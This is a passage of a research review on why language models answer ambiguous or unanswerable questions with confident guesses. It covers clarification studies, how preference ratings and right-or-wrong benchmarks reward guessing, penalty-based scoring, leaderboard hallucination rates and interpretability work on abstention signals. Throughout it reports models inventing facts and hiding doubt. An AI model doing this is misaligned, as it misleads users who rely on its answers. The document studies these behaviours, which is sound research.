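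The models' age may also matter, since the newest one Su and Cardie tested, GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025. Wen and colleagues tested research agents including the newer GPT-5.4, which had search tools but no warning that requests might be incomplete. When they removed one kind of detail, such as the period or a technical term, GPT-5.4 asked the user for clarification in at most 9.5% of runs. When they removed every kind they could, it asked in 12.6% to 18.1% of runs, depending on the test set, and showed no sign of noticing a gap in 55% to 74% of the requests.

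A newer model doesn't necessarily ask more questions. DR Tulu, a small model trained for research tasks, ran with the same software and tools as GPT-5.4 and asked in at most 1% of runs. The results for GPT-5.4 alone better support the idea that obvious gaps prompt more questions, because the same model asked more often when more information was missing.

A third difference is what the models were told to do. Su and Cardie told their models to answer the questions, while Li and colleagues encouraged eleven coding agents to ask about unclear programming tasks. The questions in the agents' first replies covered 77% to 87% of the main points that needed clarifying, and 54% to 66% of the missing technical requirements. Models can therefore ask relevant questions when the prompt encourages them to. But every task was unclear, so the test doesn't show whether the agents would also have asked about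 clear ones.

Instructing a model to refuse ambiguous questions may not always stop it from answering them. Su and Cardie's appendix reports accuracy for runs labelled "refuse if ambiguous". GPT-4.1 answered 52.0% of the ambiguous questions correctly in these runs, compared with 53.2% in the ordinary ones. If the label means that the prompt included an instruction to refuse, the instruction seems to have had little effect on GPT-4.1.

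### Unanswerable questions and reasoning training

Ambiguous questions are one of several kinds that a model should not answer directly. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that also include questions with false premises, unknown answers or missing facts. In one question, a user says that a vet prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't state the dog's weight.

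The researchers counted a reply as an abstention if it avoided a definite answer, whether by asking a question, pointing out what was missing or giving a partial answer with a caveat. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, made these judgements and was right on 88% of a human-checked sample. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a medical set. Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well, although larger models recall many more facts.

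Training models to write out their reasoning made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in maths and science, which reasoning training emphasises. The researchers tested this by taking problems that state facts before asking a question and deleting those facts. The reasoning models often made up the missing facts and solved the resulting problem.

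When the researchers let s1.1, one of the reasoning models, think for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, it solved more of the answerable problems but abstained no more often, and on one test less often. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Doubt appeared more often in the reasoning than in the final answers, so users did not see some of it.

The released versions of Tülu 3, an open model, show where in post-training this change can occur. Training on example answers and then on human preferences made the model abstain more on most kinds of unanswerable question. The next stage rewarded answers that a program could check, mainly in maths, and the model then abstained less. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that such clear-cut rewards make a model more likely to give definite answers.

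Thinking before a reply may not itself be the problem. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) used conversations from a game in which an architect describes a structure and a builder places the blocks. They had models take over at points where a question might be useful. The prompt required the builder to ask if an instruction was unclear. Llama 2 asked 276 questions with this prompt and 303 when also told to think step by step. The increase is small, but it suggests that reasoning can lead to more questions when the task calls for them. Reasoning training may reduce abstention because of the answers it rewards or gives as examples.

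AbstentionBench tested models from 2025 or earlier. Both ordinary and reasoning models did better with a system prompt that described when to abstain, so their scores without it don't show the best they can do.

### How ratings can discourage questions

Preference training could discourage clarifying questions even if nobody intends it to. A rater usually sees the conversation so far and ranks several possible replies. "Quvenzhané Wallis" looks like a complete answer to the question about Annie, while "Which film do you mean?" doesn't give the rater an answer yet. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this is why assistants tend to assume one reading. Developers also often keep only the majority choice when raters disagree, which favours whichever reading most raters have in mind.

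Zhang and colleagues propose rating a clarifying question only after the user has answered it and the model has replied again. The score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. If three users each mean a different Annie film, any single answer scores 1/3. A clarifying question scores 1 if the model can then name the right actress for each film. Ties go to the direct answer, so the method doesn't train a model to ask about questions that are already clear.

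Under this method, a model that can name only one of the three actresses scores 1/3 whether or not it asks for clarification, so the tie favours guessing. The model's knowledge of the films would have to improve before its questions would improve.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4 play the users. They measured success with F1, which is high only if a model gives most of the answers users want and few others. The new ratings improved F1 by 4–5% compared with ratings of single replies. In another test, the new ratings improved the models' decisions about when to ask by 3%.

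This is evidence that single-reply ratings are worse for training models to clarify, but it only partly tests whether those ratings cause assistants to avoid clarifying. The researchers had trained the models on examples of clarifying questions before they compared the two kinds of rating. They also derived the ratings from simulated users and lists of accepted answers, so the experiment doesn't show what human raters prefer.

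*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people directly. It studied grounding acts, which speakers use to check or show that they understand each other. These include clarifying questions about what someone meant, follow-up questions that ask for more, and acknowledgements such as "I see". The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three settings and had GPT-3.5 write the expert's next message at each point.

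| Setting | Follow-up questions, people | Follow-up questions, GPT-3.5 | Clarifying questions, people | Clarifying questions, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% | 10.8% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Teaching English | 12.0% | 11.6% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Persuasion | 8.2% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0% |

On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. In one lesson, a student said she was the leader of her class, like a president or mayor. The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 instead congratulated her and told her it was a big responsibility.

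Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training reduces grounding, but their comparison of two versions of the open model Mistral gives this only limited support. In the emotional support conversations, follow-up questions fell from 20.0% of messages to 16.0% after preference training, but the margins of error overlap. Clarifying questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, and acknowledgements from 12.1% to 19.1%. However, the version with preference training matched people's timing slightly less well for all three.

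The Tülu results also count against the idea that preference training always makes models worse at abstaining, since it improved abstention on most kinds of question. The effect probably depends on which replies the raters see and reward. Preference training can't be the only cause of unsupported answers, because the largest GPT-3 had none and still answered nearly every TruthfulQA question.

### Why supplied documents can make matters worse

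Many systems search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. This can fill gaps in a model's knowledge, but a passage about one Annie film gives the model an answer without indicating that there are others.

Su and Cardie repeated their tests with Wikipedia passages in the prompt. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but the models asked for clarification even less often. On ambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3% and Qwen2.5-14B's from 1.9% to 1.0%. The other seven models already asked so rarely that their rates could hardly fall. The evidence for a decline is therefore about 30 fewer clarifying questions across three models.

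With the passages, the models became slightly better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, even though they asked for clarification even less often. Accuracy, again averaged over ambiguous and clear questions, improved for nine of the ten models, and the mean rose from 56% to 60%. GPT-4o recognised fewer of the ambiguous questions (62.4%, down from 80.3%), but it also labelled far fewer clear questions ambiguous.

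The passages seem to tend to support one reading. For nine of the ten models, accuracy improved more on the original ambiguous questions than on versions rewritten to specify each reading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, gained 6.4 points on the originals and lost 0.3 on the rewritten questions. We would expect this if a search for an ambiguous question mostly finds pages about its most common meaning.

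A question can also be clear when the supplied text doesn't contain the answer. AbstentionBench puts these questions in a separate category, underspecified context, which was the main exception to Tülu's progress. After post-training, the model was less likely to abstain on them than its base model, and its abstention rate fell sharply after the stage that used example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples included few prompts of this kind. If nearly every passage in training contains the answer, a model may learn to extract an answer from any passage.

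Letting an agent search for longer doesn't solve this problem. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, all three agents found more new documents when requests were very vague. But the share of later search terms that came from what they had read didn't rise, and the share from the user's request fell. Most of the agents increasingly used terms that appeared in neither. No document could supply the missing detail, because it was about what the user intended.

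### When is a guess the better reply?

When a model asks a clarifying question, the user has to read it, answer it and wait. A simple calculation shows when asking is worthwhile. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1. Let p be the probability that the model has assumed the right reading, c the value lost when the user has to answer a clarifying question, and d the value lost when the user has to correct a wrong assumption. Suppose also that the model can answer every reading and that the user notices a wrong assumption if the model states it.

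| Reply | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Answer without stating the assumption | p |
| Ask first | 1 − c |
| Answer and state the assumption | 1 − (1 − p) × d |

In the Annie example, half of the users mean the 2014 film, so p is 0.5 if the model chooses that one. If c is 0.1 and d is 0.15, a silent guess is worth 0.50, asking is worth 0.90, and answering with a stated assumption is worth 0.925. If the user has to read a long report before discovering the mistake, d might be 0.6. Stating the assumption is then worth 0.70, so asking is better. In the dog's medicine example, d is larger still because a wrong guess about the weight could do harm before anyone corrects it.

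In programming tasks, p can be very small. In ClarEval, GPT-4o's programs passed the tests 8.9% of the time when it worked from unclear descriptions and 89.0% when it worked from clarified ones. Good questions keep c low. GPT-5-Coder tended to combine its questions in one message and needed 1.5 turns on average to obtain a missing requirement, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked about one detail at a time and needed 2.4.

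Stating an assumption didn't reliably help the research agents. In three of the four conditions that Wen and colleagues tested, the agents' quality dropped further from their results on complete requests when they stated an assumption than when they noticed no gap. One request asked how temperature affects the traps that the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* makes to catch worms. When the researchers replaced the name with "a fungus", DR Tulu stated its interpretation of the question and then discussed other fungi, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Wen and colleagues point out that the gaps agents notice may be the more serious ones. Also, the main reason to state an assumption is to let the user correct it, and users couldn't do that in this test because it scored only the first report.

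Prompting a model to ask more questions can make it ask too many. When Shaikh and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a prompt meant to encourage grounding, its follow-up questions in the emotional support conversations rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of messages, well above the human rate of 27.9%. Its clarifying questions rose only to 1.2%, and their timing matched people's no better than chance.

People often act on a guess too. In the building game that Madge and colleagues studied, 77% of the conversations contained a clarifying question, but these questions were mostly about missing task details, such as a block's colour. Of 40 ambiguous references, such as "the previous one", only one was followed closely by a clarifying question. Builders usually placed a block and then asked something like "like that?" Llama 3.3 asked about 5 of the 16 ambiguous references to objects in the game, while the human builders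 asked about none. The builders could guess safely because the architect saw each block as soon as it appeared and could correct a mistake within a turn or two.

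## Does later training reduce guessing or reward it?

Post-training can make a model guess less or more, depending on the examples it contains and the answers it rewards. On most tests of language models, a wrong guess scores no lower than "I don't know", and a lucky guess earns a point.

### What post-training repairs and what it can damage

Post-training works well against some errors. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which training on human preferences, or on another model's feedback, reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Web text usually contains the correction as well as the myth, so post-training may only need to make the correction more likely. If the text never mentions someone's birthday, there is no correct answer to make more likely, and the best post-training can do is teach the model to abstain.

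Post-training can worsen a model's calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) charts the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 0.7 percentage points to 7.4.

Those charts used the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the answer options. Humanity's Last Exam, a newer test with 2,500 expert-level questions, uses the confidence models state in their responses. When Kalai and colleagues reviewed it, no reported score was above 30%, and most models had calibration errors above 70%. A model that gave 90% confidence for every answer and got 15% right would have an error of 75 points. The two measurements are too different to show that calibration has worsened since GPT-4, but the exam results show that post-trained models could be very overconfident on hard questions.

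A model can become more reliable as it loses calibration. For example, a model that has learned to say "I don't know" about strangers' birthdays no longer matches the frequencies in its training text, but it is more reliable. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a well-behaved assistant to be poorly calibrated in this sense. Miscalibration is harmful when, as on the exam, a model's confidence gives little warning that an answer is wrong.

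### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't have

Post-training often begins with example answers, and the people who write them can't easily tell which facts the model has already learned. Suppose an example asks when an obscure novelist was born and gives the answer "4 May 1931". If the model has learned the date, the example trains it to state a fact it has learned. If it hasn't, it can reduce its loss only by memorising the date or by becoming more likely to produce dates in general. Memorising the date helps only with questions about that novelist's birthday, while the tendency to produce dates carries over to every similar question.

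In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on short factual questions, varying the share whose answers the model didn't already have. The model learned new facts more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned them, it made more errors on other questions, roughly in proportion to the number of new facts it had learned. Kalai and colleagues summarise the pattern by saying that hallucinations fell at first and then rose. The fall probably came from the model learning how to answer with facts it already had. Stopping training early avoided much of the harm, because the model had not yet memorised most of the new facts.

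Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that when a fine-tuned model was asked questions unlike anything it knew, its answers drifted towards a default that depended on the answers attached to the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. A model trained on specific answers to those examples gave specific answers to other unfamiliar questions too, but when the researchers changed the training answers to "I don't know", the model learned to say that instead.

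Both studies changed the fine-tuning data and observed the effect, so they are good evidence that such examples can cause guessing. They don't show how much of the guessing in commercial assistants comes from this source. That depends on how many examples go beyond a model's knowledge, which outsiders can't check, and on whether later stages of training undo the habit. The released versions of Tülu 3, for instance, abstained more on most kinds of unanswerable question after training on example answers.

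### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours a guess

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A model whose best answer has probability p of being right has an expected score of p if it answers and zero if it abstains. Answering is better whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday guess with a 1-in-365 chance. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, as long as some answer earns the point. Web search doesn't change the conclusion, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

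To see how common such scoring is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025:

| How the test awards credit | Tests | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR | None |
| Agreement with a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
| Multiple choice or a reference answer | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
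| Following instructions about form | IFEval | None |
| Code that passes tests | SWE-bench | None |
| A model's rating from 1 to 10 | WildBench | Some |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its grading instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations, so "I don't know" could score below an invented answer. A language model used as a grader may also mark a long wrong answer as correct, which further rewards guessing.

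The tests in the table don't all encourage invented facts equally. IFEval includes tasks such as writing more than 300 words without a comma, where "I don't know" would be an odd reply. In programming, a failed patch may waste a reviewer's time, but it isn't a false statement about the world. The argument applies most directly to factual questions that a model must answer in its own words.

### Setting a penalty for wrong answers

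Some human exams discourage guessing by taking points away for wrong answers. India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, does this, and the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues propose the same for language models, with a penalty that depends on a confidence target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

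p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t. The pt terms cancel, leaving p > t. To get the highest score, a model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is above the target.

| Target t | Penalty | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

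The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a confidence target of 0.75. The penalty should be 3 (0.75/0.25), as in the Nature version. With a penalty of 2, answering is worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.

Giving credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalising errors. If a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, a model again does best by answering only when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their experiments because they found it easier to explain.

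A target works for an ambiguous question only if the model's confidence accounts for the user's possible meanings. In the Annie example, the model would still answer "Aileen Quinn" at a target of 0.5, for an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The test would also have to count a question such as "Which film do you mean?" as an abstention, whereas right-or-wrong grading counts it as a failure.

### Telling the model how it will score

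Researchers have penalised errors in tests for decades, usually without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues argue that the prompt should state the scoring rule, and call this an open rubric. If the rule is unstated, the choice of penalty determines whether a model that often abstains scores higher than one that often guesses, even though each may be right for some purpose. An open rubric lets the same model guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

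Two OpenAI models illustrate the difference. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, first with no mention of scoring and then with an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would count:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
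| o4-mini | Best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but with it GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead. The instruction led GPT-5-mini to answer an additional 62% or so of the test's questions, which added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 of wrong ones. Only about one in eleven of the extra guesses was right, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have gotten wrong.

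The main experiment asked whether each kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. A model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it says "I don't know". The researchers ran this check on four models in February 2026, again with SimpleQA. They report accuracy and a net score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The difference between the two gives the error rates in this table:

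| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

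The results with a penalty are stronger evidence for open rubrics than the result at zero. Abstaining can't help when errors carry no penalty, so the test at zero used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The gains there were also small, at one or two points.

Stating the rule changed the models' behaviour even without the check. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's net score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Models also abstained more as the stated target rose, with one exception. But they didn't abstain nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that the model was right less than 75% of the time when it answered, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above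 that level.

The experiment shows that different scoring would favour a different product decision. It changed prompts and added a checking step but did not train a model, so it does not show whether a model trained under open rubrics would guess less in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could learn to be careful only when a prompt mentions penalties. Their scoring also does not account for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1931", which are often more useful than a flat claim or a refusal.

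### Do scoreboards drive training choices?

The proof shows which behaviour earns the highest score on an accuracy test. It explains why real models guess only if developers train and select their models for such scores. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, including when they choose data and algorithms. As evidence, they note which tests developers publicise. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, includes results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Developers clearly care about these scores, but we can't tell from a published score what a developer gave up to get it. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, so they may know more about such decisions than they report. They also have an interest in an explanation that places much of the responsibility on shared tests.

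The best evidence from training itself is that Tülu 3 abstained less after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check. This is the effect expected from the scoring argument, although it came from the developers' own reward rather than a leaderboard. Developers can change such a reward without waiting for leaderboards to change.

OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scored below the older o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, so developers can sometimes resist the pressure to reward guessing. The best-guess experiment suggests that they could also avoid the conflict by training a model to abstain by default and telling it to guess on accuracy tests.

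Leaderboards also can't be the only cause of guessing, since GPT-3 guessed without any post-training and human raters' dislike of doubt can add to the problem. Even if every leaderboard penalised errors, a company might still worry that customers would leave an assistant that often said "I don't know". Accuracy scoring therefore explains why guessing persists better than it explains how guessing starts.

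### How often current models guess

One widely used leaderboard has already changed its scoring in the direction that Kalai and colleagues recommend. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one and an abstention counts as zero, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. The overall score runs from −100 to 100.

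At first, most models scored below zero, which is what a program would score by refusing every question. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models had a positive score and that Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page showed GPT-6 Astra leading with 44. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the harder version, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

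The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which it defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that aren't fully correct. A rate of 80% means that 80% of those responses are wrong, not 80% of all the model's answers. The table combines the published figures, and its last column leaves out partial answers.

| Model | Version of test | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of answers given |
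|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | Original | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 54% | 40% | 6% | 88% | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |

Google's models changed the most. Gemini 4 Carbon was tested on harder questions than Gemini 3 Pro and gave the right answer only slightly more often, but it gave about an eighth as many wrong answers. Nearly all of the improvement in its net score therefore comes from abstaining when it would have been wrong. Greater knowledge alone would not produce this, because when Gemini 3 Pro did not give a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time.

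The penalty for wrong answers may have led Google's newer models to abstain more, but the scores don show why they do. The timing fits. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news report, describes how Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro and two other tests from its main index and added others, including AA-Omniscience. From then on, a wrong answer could lower a model's position on a prominent leaderboard. However, AA-Omniscience was only one of ten tests in the index in September 2026.

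Anthropic's models moved in the other direction under the same penalty. When the test began, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that they had the three lowest hallucination rates, 28% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 48% for both Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus. Claude Fable 5.1 has a rate of about 69%, but also the highest accuracy of any model on the current version. With a penalty of 1, answering at 51% confidence still raises the expected score, so a knowledgeable model can score well while guessing often.

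A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model is useful. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Kalai and colleagues point out that it may be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, but one with a little knowledge has to estimate whether that is enough to answer. On the current version, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three on net score, so it must correctly answer no more than about half of the questions.

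These figures come from a single company, Artificial Analysis, which used a language model to write the questions. Memorised answers don't seem to be a serious problem, since the company found an average difference of only 0.2 points across 86 models between scores on the questions it has published and those it keeps private.

Developers have begun to report similar figures. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 as a recent use of the net score. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, without web search, was right on 60.1% of Anthropic's internal set of hard questions and unsure on 12.9%. The remaining 27.0% must have been wrong answers, which make up 31% of the answers it gave. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 41% of the same questions.

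Which model scores best depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 68 and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 59. At the test's penalty of 1, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46 and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54. If their answers stayed the same, a penalty of 3 would put Gemini 4 Carbon at about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 close to zero, and a penalty of 9 would put them at about 18 and −130. Claude Fable 5.1 might abstain more if the prompt stated the higher penalty, though the four models tested in February 2026 didn't adjust enough when their prompts stated it.

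## What happens inside a model when it answers without support?

Researchers have found several signals inside language models that distinguish, at least roughly, a guess from a fact the model has learned. Test scores measure how often a model guesses, but they don't reveal these signals. Researchers have also altered the signals in running models to see whether the answers change.

### Layers, heads and directions

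A model represents each token in a prompt as a list of numbers. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, each list has 2,560 numbers and passes through 36 layers. Each layer adds its output to the numbers in the list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

A layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads add information from earlier tokens to each token's list, so the list for "Jordan" can also reflect the "Michael" before it. The MLP then processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to calculate a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

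Researchers often look for a direction in the residual stream, meaning a pattern of change in its numbers that goes with a particular property of the text. In an invented example with only two numbers per name, familiar names average (3, 1) and unfamiliar names average (1, 2). Subtracting the unfamiliar average from the familiar one gives the direction (2, −1). To measure how familiar a new name is, researchers multiply its first number by 2 and its second by −1, then add the results. The average familiar name scores 5 and the average unfamiliar name scores 0.

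If a direction separates the two groups, the residual stream contains the information, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers add the direction to the list while the model is running, a technique called steering:

new list = old list + m × direction

The number m sets the strength of the change, and a negative m pushes the opposite way. If steering with this direction changes the answers much more than steering with a random direction of the same size, this direction affects what the model does.

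### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for directions that mark whether a model can recall facts about a name. They tested Google's Gemma 2 models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the names in between.

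They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. For each direction, they compared how often it was active on known and unknown names. The directions that best separated the two worked for all four kinds of name and lay in the middle layers. One was active on real names such as "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on altered or invented ones such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The second direction was also more active on the titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

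The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the directions also affected the chat model. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names, it declined to answer some of them. Adding the unknown-name direction made it decline nearly all of them, and removing that direction made it decline far fewer. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist.

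These changes were large, about twice the size of the residual stream in the relevant layers. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment therefore shows that the directions can control whether a model declines, but not that they usually do so at their ordinary strength.

The directions also affect recall. Certain attention heads in later layers retrieve facts about a name by attending to it, and they attend more strongly to known names. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even for known names. A model that treats a name as unfamiliar may therefore be less able to retrieve stored facts about that name.

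A model can recognize a name and still get facts about it wrong. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post that extends the work to other languages, reports that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Steering still worked in that case, so the mechanism seems to operate whether or not the stored fact is right.

### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how a similar signal works in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave the model the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". When they put the same question in a user's message, it answered that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

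To trace the difference, the researchers built a replacement for the model's MLPs out of 30 million features, which are internal signals that often have a recognisable meaning. They then mapped how the features active on a prompt strengthened or weakened each other. Because the replacement is approximate, they tested each map by changing the features in the real model.

The chat format itself seems to activate "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default. For a question about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress it, and the model answers "Basketball".

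The main tests supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features as the model processed the question about Batkin, it named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features for the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make it decline to answer the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

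The account also suggests how a model can come to give an invented answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model had learned about Karpathy. They weakened the tendency to decline, although the model didn't have the fact it needed. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline. When the model was asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the known-answer features stayed inactive and it declined without any intervention.

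If this is how the error usually arises, models should make up facts most often about people they recognize but about whom they lack, or can't easily recall, the relevant facts. Testing two researchers' names isn't enough to establish that. The method also gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Their experiments show that the mechanism exists in one model, but not what share of that model's errors it causes.

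### Weighing an answer against "I don't know"

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the choice between answering and abstaining in many more cases. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They first listed 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and the "I" of "I don't know", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. The model's preference is then

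margin = logit of the best answering token − logit of the best abstaining token

When the margin is positive, the best answering token is more probable than the best abstaining one. At a margin of 3, it is about 20 times as probable. The researchers calculated the margin before the model wrote anything, and its sign correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

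The study used 1,000 questions from each of three test sets, and half of the questions were answerable. The percentages in the table are averages over the ten models, calculated from the published results.

| Test set | Why the other half have no answer | Unanswerable questions with a margin favouring an answer | Answerable questions with a margin favouring abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | They concern unsolved problems or future events | 33% | 24% |
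| SQuAD 2.0 | The supplied passage doesn't contain the answer | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | One of the documents needed is missing | 10% | 42% |
| All | | 27% | 29% |

The margin usually differed between the two kinds of question. Nguyen and colleagues measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. AUROC averaged 0.811 and ranged from 0.640 for the smallest Llama model on SQuAD 2.0 to 0.913 for the larger Qwen model on MuSiQue. The margin still favoured an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates ranging from 11% for the larger Qwen model to 41% for the smaller Gemma model.

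### Finding the parts that matter

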